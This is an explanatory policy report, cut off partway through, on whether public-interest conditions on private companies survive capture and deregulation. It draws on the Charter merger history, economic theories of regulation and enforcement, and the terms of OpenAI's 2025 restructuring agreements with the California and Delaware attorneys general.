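# Whether Public-Interest Conditions on Private AI Firms Survive Regulatory Capture and Deregulation

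## What a public-interest condition is and how it can fail

In May 2016 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) let Charter Communications buy two other cable companies on the condition that it extend high-speed internet service to 2 million more customers within five years, including 1 million in areas a competitor already served. In April 2017, after a change of administration, a new Republican-led commission voted to drop the requirement to build in competitors' territory, as Fortune's *FCC Reverses Another Obama-Era Rule With Charter Communications Decision* (2017) reported.

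Charter's promise was a public-interest condition, which is a private company's duty to serve a stated public purpose. The company accepts the duty or a government imposes it, often in return for an approval. Governments attach such conditions to mergers, hospital sales and corporate restructurings, usually without taking shares in the company and often without creating a permanent body to supervise it. In October 2025, according to Delaware News (2025), Delaware's attorney general (the state's chief legal officer, who also supervises charities) obtained commitments from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as a condition of not objecting to the company's restructuring. Other industries have long faced the question of whether such promises outlast the officials who obtained them, but the question is new in AI.

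Conditions often require more than general law does. A critical post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, describes merger commitments that neither the Communications Act nor the FCC's rules required at the time, including a promise to follow net neutrality practices (roughly, treating all internet traffic alike). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that companies make such promises under coercion, because their merger will be rejected if they refuse, and that merging firms are in no position to challenge them. Both complaints are about fairness, but they also matter for durability. A company that promised under pressure has a reason to seek release once the deal has closed, and if no general law requires the same conduct, the company can stop once the condition is lifted.

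Companies do try to get out of conditions they have accepted. The Los Angeles Times' *Spectrum, like other big companies, seeks to abandon its merger promises* (2020) describes three attempts from around the middle of 2020. Charter asked the FCC to end two of its merger conditions two years early. T-Mobile asked California's utilities commission to overturn several conditions on its merger with Sprint. The hospital chain Sutter Health tried to delay court review of an antitrust settlement, but a judge refused.

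### Legal forms, ranked by who can undo them

How easily a condition disappears depends partly on who has the legal power to remove it. The forms below are listed from weakest to strongest on that measure.

| Legal form | Who can undo it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The company alone | Damage to its reputation |
| Executive order | Any later president | Usually nothing beyond a signature |
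| Agreement attached to an approval | The approving authority, or both parties together, depending on the terms | The agreement's own terms and the authority's procedures |
| Consent order | The agency or court that issued it | A showing that law, facts or (for some agencies) the public interest call for a change |
| Statute | The legislature | Passage of a new law |

Executive orders mostly instruct government officials and reach private companies indirectly, for instance through the terms of federal contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) follows one such contract requirement through four presidencies. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked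 Bush's in 2009, each within weeks of taking office. Donald Trump likewise revoked the October 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI on his first day back in office, fifteen months after it was issued. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda listed in The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Congress can also nullify an order that rests on power it delegated to the president, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* notes.

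How easily an agreement attached to an approval can be changed depends on its drafting. The FCC kept the power to reconsider its own merger order, so a change in its membership was enough to change Charter's duties. The October 2025 memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general is harder for one side to undo, because it ends only with the written consent of both sides and disputes go to a state court (California Attorney General, 2025).

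A consent order is a binding agency or court order whose terms the company has agreed to. On paper, it is hard to change. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and antitrust agency, published a rule in the Federal Register (2000) requiring anyone who asks it to reopen an order to show that law or facts have changed or that the public interest requires a modification. The agency called this a heavy burden and added that a company cannot escape its obligations merely because its competitors do not have them.

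That burden falls on whoever asks, and it did little to bind the agency itself in the case of Rytr, which sells AI writing tools. In December 2024 the FTC barred Rytr for 20 years from selling any service that generates customer reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the White House, in a July 2025 plan, told the agency to review all its orders for undue burdens on AI innovation, and that the FTC set the Rytr order aside that December, after one year, under a chairman who had dissented from the original case. The agency reasoned that the conduct in its own complaint had never violated the law.

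When a court issues the order, it is called a consent decree, and a judge, who does not leave office with the administration, decides whether to change it. The party seeking the change must prove a "significant change" in law or fact. According to the D.C. Circuit (2018), a federal appeals court, a change in law qualifies if it legalizes what the decree was meant to prevent or otherwise materially alters the governing law. A statute is even harder to remove because repeal requires a legislative majority and normally the signature of a president or governor. State statutes, however, are also vulnerable to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

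A lower-ranked form can be harder to end than a higher-ranked one. A new attorney general cannot end an agreement like California's without the company's consent, whereas a new FTC majority could end the Rytr order by itself. But requiring consent offers no protection if the company and the new attorney general both want to end the agreement. The ranking also doesn't account for whether anyone checks that the company is doing what it promised.

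### What public shares or a permanent regulator would add

A government that owns shares in a company has votes, and the terms may also give it board seats or a veto over a sale. It can use these rights on decisions that nobody foresaw when the deal closed. A standing authority is a permanent public body with continuing legal power to inspect a company and give it orders. It can demand records, look for breaches and write new requirements as the business changes.

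Without either, the public side has only the text fixed on the day of approval and whatever right it has to sue over that text. Its bargaining power peaks just before approval and falls sharply afterward, since undoing a completed merger or restructuring is slow and costly. Enforcement then depends on an official choosing to spend staff time and money on an old promise that a predecessor may well have negotiated.

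A condition with fixed wording can also become outdated. In its 2020 petition, Charter argued that its conditions were out of date because the video streaming market had become "almost unrecognizable compared to what existed in 2016." The Los Angeles Times columnist replied that everyone had expected streaming to grow, and that this expectation was part of the case for the merger. He may well have been right about Charter, but Charter's argument will be harder to dismiss when AI companies make it, because their products change within months.

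Still, neither government shares nor a standing regulator guarantees that a condition will last. The FCC oversaw Charter both before and after the merger, and it dropped the 2016 requirement. Elections also change the officials who vote a government's shares.

### Capture, deregulation and repeals that serve the public

When a condition disappears, critics tend to blame regulatory capture. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as industry influence on policymakers that leads to a policy outcome against the public interest. This definition excludes bad policies that no company sought and lobbying that leads to good ones. Capture can also add rules, as in the classic account, where established firms press for strict requirements, such as licenses, that keep new competitors out.

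Deregulation is a government's deliberate repeal, delay or narrowing of rules, whether or not industry influence caused it. An administration that has always favored fewer rules can deregulate without any company's help, and a captured agency can stop applying its rules without changing them.

The 2017 Charter vote is hard to classify. The industry influence came from Charter's smaller rivals. The American Cable Association, whose members feared that a much larger company would build in their territory, petitioned for the repeal and met with commissioners in the weeks before it. But Ajit Pai, the new chairman, had opposed the requirement as a commissioner in 2016 and hardly needed persuading. He argued publicly, in *Statement Of FCC Chairman Ajit Pai*, that connections built where service already existed would count toward the 2 million total and so reduce the number built for homes with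 no service.

Next TV's *FCC Votes to Reverse Charter Overbuild Condition* adds that Mignon Clyburn, the only Democrat then on the commission, concurred because the total stayed at 2 million and more of it could now go to unserved homes. Tom Wheeler, the chairman who had imposed the overbuild requirement, had defended it as a way to give customers new choices through competition. Whether the reversal counts as capture therefore depends on whether a first connection for some households is worth more than a second provider for others, which evidence about lobbying cannot settle.

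In September 2026, *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reported that a new political group with ties to the AI industry was paying for a burst of advertising in the Democratic primary for Delaware attorney general, an office that holds such promises. This is an attempt at influence, and it would become capture only if the office then acted against the public interest because of it. OpenAI's promises in Delaware also have not yet been through a change of party, since Democrats kept every statewide office there in November 2026 (Byrne, 2026, *Delaware Democrats deliver big wins in statewide races*).

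### Six ways a condition fails

A condition fails when its term runs out, a government repeals it, officials stop enforcing it, officials reinterpret it, the company breaks it without anyone noticing, or the company escapes it through a sale, a bankruptcy or a new corporate structure. A safeguard against one of these failures may not prevent another. For example, a longer term does not help anyone detect a breach, and even the best monitor (an outside person or firm that checks compliance) cannot stop a repeal.

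The Charter merger provides examples of several of these. One of its conditions banned data caps (monthly usage limits above which customers pay more) for seven years, until May 2023, regardless of how much competition existed by then. An escape clause let Charter ask to shorten the term to five years, which it did in June 2020. Next TV's *Charter Withdraws Request to Exit Two Time Warner Merger Conditions* reports that the company withdrew the request as Pai's chairmanship was ending, with the ban still in force. A change of government protected this condition, although another change four years earlier had cut one back.

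An agency can also let a condition fall without repealing it, by declining to defend it in court. Two more of Charter's conditions ended this way. One forbade the company to charge video services such as Netflix for connecting to its network, and the other required it to offer steeply discounted service to needy customers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, challenged them together with three Charter customers, who argued that the conditions had pushed up their bills. According to Justia's *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. Federal Communications Commission* (2020), the court struck down both conditions because the FCC declined to defend them on their merits. The suit also challenged the data-cap ban and the build-out requirement, but those survived because none of the challengers could show an injury that entitled them to sue.

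Officials can reinterpret a condition, changing what it requires without changing its wording. Vague wording makes this easier. The FCC judges mergers by whether they serve the public interest. Under that standard, companies once offered to respect net neutrality. *US FCC previews enforcement of voluntary commitments through approvals* (Brown, 2025) reports that in 2025 companies made commitments that helped them win approval, including ending their diversity programs. A condition that binds a company only to "the public interest" or "its mission" can be reinterpreted in the same way by whoever holds office next.

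Any count of known failures is too low because it omits undetected breaches. How many breaches go undetected depends on what the company promised. Outsiders can count new cable connections, and Charter also had an independent compliance officer who filed with the FCC. A promise that directors will put safety ahead of profit gives outsiders much less to count.

A firm can escape a public-interest condition without breaching it. The duty binds a particular legal entity, and if that entity sells the business, goes bankrupt or passes its work to an affiliate, whoever takes over may have no duty to the public unless the original terms covered successors. Even in the OpenAI agreement, some of the nonprofit parent's powers last only while it holds a certain class of stock, which its board is free to give up.

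### Survival on paper and survival in practice

A condition survives in practice only if it changes how the company behaves. If that effect fades while the text remains in force, the condition has eroded, even though it survives on paper. A search of the statute book or the agency's docket will not reveal this erosion.

Charter's data-cap ban shows how hard it can be to tell whether a condition still restrains a company or survives only as text. When Charter asked to be released from the ban, it said it had no plans to introduce caps. If that was true, the ban was changing nothing. Matt Wood of the consumer group Free Press asked why a rational business would seek permission for something it did not intend to do. Charter's own argument lends him some support, since the company said it wanted a level playing field and its main competitors used data caps or allowances. The ban probably did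 restrain Charter, but nobody can observe what the company would have done without it.

Some kinds of evidence fill that gap better than others. The record of AI companies is the most direct evidence, but it covers only about three years, too short for most conditions to have reached their expiry dates or outlived several governments. Hospitals, telephone companies and other industries offer decades of history, including sales, bankruptcies and repeated changes of governing party, but outsiders can inspect their services more easily than those of AI companies. Statistical studies compare many firms or states at once, but governments that repeal a rule tend to differ in other ways from those that keep it. Field experiments avoid this problem by assigning inspections or auditors at random, so any systematic difference in the results must come from the inspections or auditors. But researchers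 can randomize only small things, such as who audits a factory, so they cannot test the effects of an election result this way.

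## Theories of capture, enforcement and durability

### Concentrated and diffuse interests

Suppose a public-interest condition costs a company $100 million a year and saves 10 million people $20 a year each. Removing it would cost the public $200 million a year, twice what the company would gain. Yet the company has reason to pay lawyers and lobbyists to fight the condition for as long as it exists, while hardly anyone will give up an afternoon to protect $20. Even people who care may leave the work to others, since if the condition survives they keep the $20 whether or not they helped. The economist Mancur Olson analyzed this free-rider problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

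George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, built a theory of regulation on Olson's work, from which he concluded that producers, as the more compact group, will organize better than consumers (ProMarket, 2021). *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) also explains why elections do not correct the imbalance. Citizens vote rarely and on everything at once, so it is not worth their time to study policies that each cost them a little. A legislator who refuses favors to ten large industries will face ten organized campaigns for a more obliging successor, and cannot stay in office on the votes of people who mildly oppose each favor. This reasoning led to Stigler's best-known claim, that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline since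 its creation in 1938.

Stigler's statistics were weaker than his claim. His better test concerned the weight limits that states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads wanted to hold back a new competitor. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where long rail hauls made trucks less of a threat to the railroads. He also tried to explain when states began licensing 11 occupations, but over half of those estimates were statistically insignificant, and he called the results "not robust." A reassessment on ProMarket, fifty years after Stigler's article, lists overclaiming first among the article's five weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture," although scholars now treat it as the source of the idea.

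The article mostly explains how industries obtain rules they want, whereas companies usually accept public-interest conditions reluctantly. Still, the imbalance should matter even more for keeping a condition than for winning it. A scandal or prominent merger can briefly draw the attention of a diffuse public, but the condition has to be defended every year because the company continues to have a reason to seek release.

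The imbalance is smaller when an organized group benefits from the condition. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, revised the theory in 1976 so that officials weigh competing interests and business does not always win. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he also notes that even rules with real safety benefits can burden small firms more than large ones, as with the cost of proving new drugs safe and effective. A large company may therefore come to defend an expensive condition if its smaller rivals must also meet it.

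Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) describes regulatory commissions as passing through a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. Public anger leads to the creation of an agency, which starts out aggressive and inexperienced. After the public loses interest, the agency hears from few people outside the industry. In old age it mostly protects the companies it oversees.

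Bernstein drew on an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate attorney who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. Olney expected the commission to increasingly take the railroads' view as it aged, and to shield them from harsher laws. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that the letter is evidence only of what one interested observer predicted, not of what the commission later did.

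A condition with no standing authority to oversee it may fare worse than one under an aging agency. The officials who negotiated the condition return to other work as soon as the deal closes, so public and official attention can fade together.

### An agency that hides what it knows

The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole argued in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) that a captured agency helps a company by withholding information. Neither Stigler nor Bernstein had explained exactly how such an agency helps.

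The parties in their model are a monopoly firm, an agency and Congress. The firm's costs are either low or high, and Congress cannot tell which, so a low-cost firm can earn extra profit by passing itself off as a high-cost one. The agency sometimes finds proof of the true cost. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it found and report that the search failed. A high-cost firm has no reason to want the proof hidden, but a low-cost firm will pay the agency to hide it, up to the value of the extra profit.

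Payment seldom means cash. In the 1988 version of the paper, Laffont and Tirole list the hope of a later job, personal friendships, a company's restraint in criticizing the agency publicly, and campaign money for politicians who have influence over it. These favors are inefficient, in that a favor worth $1 to the agency costs the firm more than $1. Congress can use that inefficiency to outbid the firm by rewarding the agency for bad news. If *R* is the firm's profit from concealment and each dollar's worth of favor costs the firm 1 + *λ* dollars, the agency will report honestly when

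reward for disclosure ≥ *R* / (1 + *λ*).

So if concealment is worth $10 million and each dollar of favor costs the firm $2, a reward of $5 million is enough. Because rewards cost public money, Congress in the model also lowers *R* by reimbursing more of the costs of a firm that appears to have high costs. This guards against capture because the firm gains less from secrecy, but it also gives the firm less reason to economize.

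The same logic applies to public-interest conditions if evidence of a breach replaces evidence about costs. An official who discovers a violation can do the company a large favor by not reporting it, and few governments pay officials more for reporting violations. Rewarding disclosure or reducing the gain from concealment would help.

Laffont and Tirole also found that a group has more influence when it benefits from hidden information, because the only favor the agency can offer is to hide information. In one version of their model, residents near a polluting plant prefer that Congress stay uninformed, since Congress then orders less production. Their pressure adds to the firm's instead of canceling it. Consumers who want the information revealed have no influence over the agency, even if they organize. This suggests that the people a condition protects gain less from lobbying the overseer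 than from having their own access to the evidence.

The model assumes that Congress serves the public, which Laffont and Tirole call "clearly an oversimplification," so it leaves out the case of a new government that wants fewer rules and doesn't care to hear about breaches. It also covers only one period. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, add later periods and ask why an official would trust a company's promise of a future reward, which no court would enforce. They answer that hiring is public, so when a company gives a good job to an accommodating official, the next official can see that accommodation is rewarded. The next official can't see a secret bribe, so the revolving door between agencies and industry is better suited to sustaining capture from one official to the next.

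Laffont and Tirole studied a problem even closer to durability, described in *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for Tirole's Nobel Prize. In the case they studied, neither the regulator nor the firm can break a long-term contract alone, but both can agree to change it. Once they have learned more about each other, they may find a change that benefits both. The firm foresees this and behaves differently under the original contract, so the overall result is worse than if neither side could renegotiate. A release from a condition can thus be sensible when an official grants it and still do damage, because companies that expect releases have less reason to arrange their business around the condition.

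The OpenAI agreement is a contract of this type. In theory, the two parties could commit themselves to its terms by promising a third party a large payment if they ever renegotiate. The Academy notes that institutions may not permit such a deal.

### How much capture, and how anyone would know

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, accept that capture is real but dispute how common and how complete it is. They call capture weak when industry influence reduces a rule's benefit but the public is still better off than with no rule, and strong when the public would do better to abolish the rule or replace it entirely. If a rule could bring net benefits of $100 million a year and influence cuts them to $40 million, the capture is weak, and repeal would cost the public the remaining $40 million a year.

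Carpenter and Moss also set a demanding standard for proving capture. Someone who alleges it should define the public interest in a way that evidence could contradict, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry deliberately sought this shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive or gained from the policy is not enough. Carpenter and Moss concede that this standard will miss some real cases, but they consider false alarms the more common error. Even the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they think comes closest to meeting the standard, lacks sufficient proof that the airlines' efforts caused the policy.

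The form of capture most relevant to public-interest conditions is what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened, left unenforced or displaced. Stigler worried instead about rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss's examples include two federal banking agencies that stopped states from applying their own mortgage laws to federally chartered lenders in the 1990s and early 2000s. Most of the AI policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed also feared weak regulation or none. Repealing rules does not fix corrosive capture, because it gives the companies what they wanted.

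Carpenter and Moss consider capture less likely when elected bodies deregulate than when an agency does so alone. A government that campaigned on fewer rules and then drops a condition may be making a mistake, but voters gave it some authority to do so.

Their most hopeful claim is that capture is preventable, "at least at the margins." They offer this as a hypothesis, supported by case studies in which courts, consumer advocates, White House review and the agencies' own procedures limited industry influence. Nearly all of these cases involve permanent US agencies. An attorney general who holds a single agreement with a single company has less of this protection, and often has no duty to invite public comment before agreeing to change it, so the argument applies only partly to such agreements. Reiss (2012) cautions that close ties to industry can also help a regulator avoid unintended harm,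 so whether they hurt the public is an empirical question.

### When breaking a promise pays

A condition can fail with no influence on anyone, if the company simply finds it cheaper to break. Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, set out the logic for crime in general in 1968. A company that cares only about money complies when

cost of complying < chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose an AI company has promised to finish safety tests before releasing a product, and the delay would cost it $100 million. If the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty must exceed $500 million to deter the company from skipping the tests, because 20% of $500 million is $100 million. If the chance is 50%, a penalty above $200 million would be enough.

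Detection also has to lead to a penalty. If officials pursue only half of the breaches they find, the chance of a penalty falls to 10% and the necessary penalty doubles to $1 billion. Elections have a similar effect. If the current official would certainly act, but there is a 20% chance that a successor will drop the case, the chance of a penalty is 16% and the penalty must exceed $625 million.

A cap on penalties can keep them from deterring violations even when monitoring is perfect. If the law allows at most $50 million, the company in the example will break its promise even if it is certain to be caught. The same is true of a company with too little money to pay a larger fine. Court orders can work better than fines in these cases because halting a release removes the gain from breaking the promise. But the order has to come before the release or soon after, since a company that reaches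 the market first may keep its customers even if a judge later rules against it.

Companies don't follow this formula exactly. Managers may misjudge the chance of detection, fear for the company's reputation or want to keep their word, so the formula is more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting what any one company will do.

### How long a condition can be expected to last

Suppose one official can drop a condition, and there is a 20% chance of this happening in each four-year term. The condition has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of surviving five terms, so about two out of three such conditions would be gone after 20 years.

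Now suppose that two officials must both agree to drop the condition, and each is willing to in 20% of terms. If their decisions are independent, both are willing in only 4% of terms (0.2 × 0.2), and the condition survives five terms with probability 0.96⁵, or about 82%. The gain depends heavily on that independence and on whether the second official can veto a release or can grant one alone.

| Who can drop the condition | Chance of losing it per term | Chance it survives five terms |
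|---|---|---|
| One official | 20% | 33% |
| Two who must agree, deciding independently | 4% | 82% |
| Two who must agree, where the second goes along with the first half the time | 10% | 59% |
| Two who must agree but always think alike | 20% | 33% |
| Either of two, independently | 36% | 11% |

Independence between offices is a strong assumption, because officials of the same party tend to share views on regulation, one national election can replace several of them, and a company can bring the same lobbyists and arguments to every office. OpenAI has made promises to both California's and Delaware's attorneys general, but a federal law that preempted state rules could weaken both sets of promises at once. A judge and an elected official are more independent of each other, because they reach office in different ways and face different pressures.

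The calculation also applies the same risk to every condition in every term. If half of all conditions instead faced no risk and the other half faced a 40% risk each term, the average risk in the first term would still be 20%, but about 54% of the conditions would survive five terms, because the fragile ones would disappear early. Old conditions that are still in force may therefore have been unusually secure from the start, which would make them a poor guide to how long new ones will last.

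Nor do these percentages cover erosion, since they measure survival only on paper.

### Patrols, alarms and third parties

Someone has to notice a breach before a penalty can matter. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways in which Congress watches agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves through audits, hearings and field visits. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information and ways to complain or sue, then responds when they do. Fire alarms take less of legislators' time and effort, and McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a Congress that seems inattentive may be relying on them.

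The same choice arises when a government watches a company. Fire alarms suit a promise whose breach hurts someone who can recognize the harm, such as a customer billed for exceeding a data cap that the company was barred from imposing. They work badly for a promise to run safety tests inside a laboratory, because a skipped test may hurt nobody for years and outsiders won't know about it. Such promises need patrols, or employees who can safely report what they see. Scholars also disagree about how well oversight works in general. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one camp that assumes officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators and another that assumes oversight is enough to prevent this.

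In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed tripartism, in which a public-interest group joins the regulator and the company as a third party. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in their negotiations, and has the same power to sue as the regulator. This addresses the problem of agencies hiding information, which Laffont and Tirole identified, since an agency gains little by hiding a document the group has already read.

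Ayres and Braithwaite's 1991 article *Tripartism* observes that the close, repeated dealings that help companies and regulators cooperate also encourage capture. The usual remedies, such as rotating staff and limiting officials' discretion, damage the cooperation that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to preserve. They also concluded that some forms of capture are desirable. For instance, an inspector who overlooks a trivial breach may get more safety in return.

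Companies can capture the watchdog group as well. The group may depend on donors with ties to the industry, or its leaders may come to enjoy having a seat at the table and want to be easy to work with. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take the "subtle and multifarious influences of interest groups" seriously enough. Their safeguard against capture was to make the seat contestable, so that a rival could replace a group that had become too lenient. That works only if there are rivals, and in a technical field few groups may have the staff to read a safety file. Some of those may take the industry's money. If the government awards the seat, one that wants fewer rules could also give it to a group that agrees.

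Outsiders sometimes use their rights to challenge a condition rather than defend it, as they did in the suit that ended two of Charter's merger conditions. The right to enforce a condition should therefore be separate from the right to challenge it, as far as the law allows.

Additional enforcers help if they catch breaches the others miss. Two enforcers who each have an independent 20% chance of spotting a breach have a 36% chance of spotting it between them, which lowers the penalty needed in the $100 million example from $500 million to about $278 million. A third raises the chance to 49% and lowers the penalty to about $205 million. Each addition helps less than the one before. If all three read the same company report, the public pays for three enforcers but the chance stays at 20%.

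Extra enforcers also add expense without improving compliance when the maximum penalty is too low to deter anyone, or when the company would have complied anyway. They can reduce enforcement, because officials who share responsibility may each leave the work to the others, the same free-rider problem that weakens the public's influence. A group that can sue may settle weak cases for money, or pursue aims that most of the people it speaks for don't share. Tripartism looks most useful where the regulator has information that outsiders lack and the penalties are large.

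### Why some reforms last

Most of these theories explain decline, but in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) the political scientist Eric Patashnik asked why some general-interest reforms last after their sponsors have left while others unravel. He attributed the difference mainly to what happens after a law passes. Reforms tend to last when they break up the institutions and alliances that could reverse them, and when companies and other groups make investments that depend on the new rules.

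After airline deregulation began in 1978, Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, new airlines entered the market, and the old ones rebuilt their routes to compete. By contrast, the 1986 tax reform closed loopholes in exchange for lower rates but left the same committees and lobbyists in place, and Congress soon began opening new loopholes.

Public-interest conditions rarely change politics much, because they bind one company and leave the office that approved the deal in place. But some have effects that are hard to reverse. Once a company has laid cable to a rural town, the town stays connected even if the company is released from its duty to build. If a ban on data caps is lifted, however, the company can impose caps by the next billing cycle. Promises to keep testing AI models for dangers are similarly easy to drop, because the company must pay for new tests with every model.

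Companies can also come to defend a rule after paying to comply with it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noted in 1992 that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to workplace limits on cotton dust once they complied with them, and suggested that the firms valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also stay in place through inertia, because new laws are hard to pass, or because the public likes it. The cause hardly affects durability in the short run, but it matters later, since a rule that survives because it protects large companies may last even after it has stopped serving anyone else.

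### Predictions that evidence can test

Capture and deregulation predict different timing. If capture is the main threat, conditions should weaken as the company's influence grows, even under the same government. If deregulation is the main threat, conditions should be removed soon after elections, even where the company did little lobbying. The other predictions concern how conditions are designed and who monitors them.

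| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Conditions weaken as a company gains influence over its overseers, even without a change of government | Losses follow elections and bear no relation to influence |
| Conditions with an organized beneficiary, such as a union or a competitor, outlast those whose benefits are spread thinly | Similar conditions survive equally often with and without one |
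| Enforcement fades as the original deal recedes, even if the text stays the same | Inspections and penalties stay steady over a condition's life |
| Overseers report more breaches when they gain from disclosure or when outsiders have the same evidence | Reporting stays the same after pay or access changes |
| Better monitoring changes conduct mainly where penalties exceed the cost of complying | Companies improve just as much where penalties are trivial, perhaps to protect their reputations |
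| Requiring a second official's consent protects a condition most when the two officials have different loyalties | Officials from the same party block releases just as often |
| Rights for outsiders to sue help most when those outsiders can see breaches | Suits succeed equally often against hidden and visible breaches |
| Duties that a company completes once survive in practice better than duties it must keep paying for | Companies fulfill continuing duties just as reliably after officials stop checking |

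## The OpenAI restructuring agreement in its first year

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California. When it wanted to restructure ten years later, it had to deal with the attorneys general of both states, because they supervise charities. A company that had started as an ordinary business would not have needed to.

### How charity law gave two states leverage

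A charity's directors must use its assets for its stated purpose and cannot simply hand them to investors. The intended beneficiaries are often too numerous or loosely defined to go to court, so the state acts for them. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under the statute cited in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), California's attorney general has primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California.

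OpenAI did not dispute that it was a charity. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its founders had considered a public charity the most effective vehicle for their mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

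From 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit ran a commercial subsidiary that capped its investors' profits. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn this subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have kept a minority stake, with no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder, and spent its money on health, education and science.

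Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had opened a review that October and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked Bonta to act too. Their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused OpenAI of allowing charitable assets to be diverted for private profit. In May OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and in late October both offices agreed not to object to a revised plan. California signed a memorandum and Delaware issued a statement of no objection, with largely the same terms.

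Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had criticized the first plan, compared the outcome with what came before. The table draws on its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| Feature | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the business | None | Approval of safety and security decisions, sole power to appoint directors, shared power to remove them |
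| Attorneys general's reach | Everything the nonprofit managed | None over the company | The nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreement's terms |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | A reported $30 billion, or roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold |

The December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company, and with it the attorneys general's oversight of the company under charity law. By keeping the nonprofit in control, Bonta and Jennings also preserved their own jurisdiction. If the nonprofit's control shrinks, charity law will cover less of what the company does.

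The states won these terms from a company that was already building political influence. The Markup (2025) reported that OpenAI increased its spending on lobbying Congress sevenfold in 2024 and hired its first lobbyists to oppose AI bills in California's capital. The agreement is therefore some evidence against the simplest version of capture theory, in which influence leads directly to weaker terms, although nobody knows what the states would have obtained from a less influential company.

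### What the memorandum requires

Ebrahim (2026), a scholar of nonprofits at Tufts University, points out that directors of a public benefit corporation normally decide for themselves how to weigh the public's interests against shareholders'. Clause 8 of the California memorandum removes that discretion on safety and security issues, where the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. The rule also appears in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document.

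How much clause 8 covers depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. The clause includes the work of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee but does not define the term generally, and OpenAI has not published a definition. The clause does not explicitly cover lobbying, for example, where profit and mission may also conflict. Because it binds directors, it has little direct effect on the many safety decisions that employees make without consulting the board.

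Clauses 9 to 11 concern the committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board and reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. Clause 9 requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Clause 10 bars the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, from sitting on the company's board but lets him attend all its meetings. Clause 11 confirms that the committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework (its published policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions) would allow the release.

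The attorney general receives a copy of the contract and must get advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The public has seen neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers.

At the time of the agreement, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The same people would therefore decide whether the company released a model and whether the nonprofit stopped the release. Clause 14 gave OpenAI one year to have at least one more director who serves only the nonprofit. Clause 15 requires an independent majority on the company's board but lets that board decide which of its members have compromising ties.

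Three clauses govern what the state and the public learn:

- Clause 17 requires the company to publish a report at least annually that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. It does not specify any measures of progress or a publication date.
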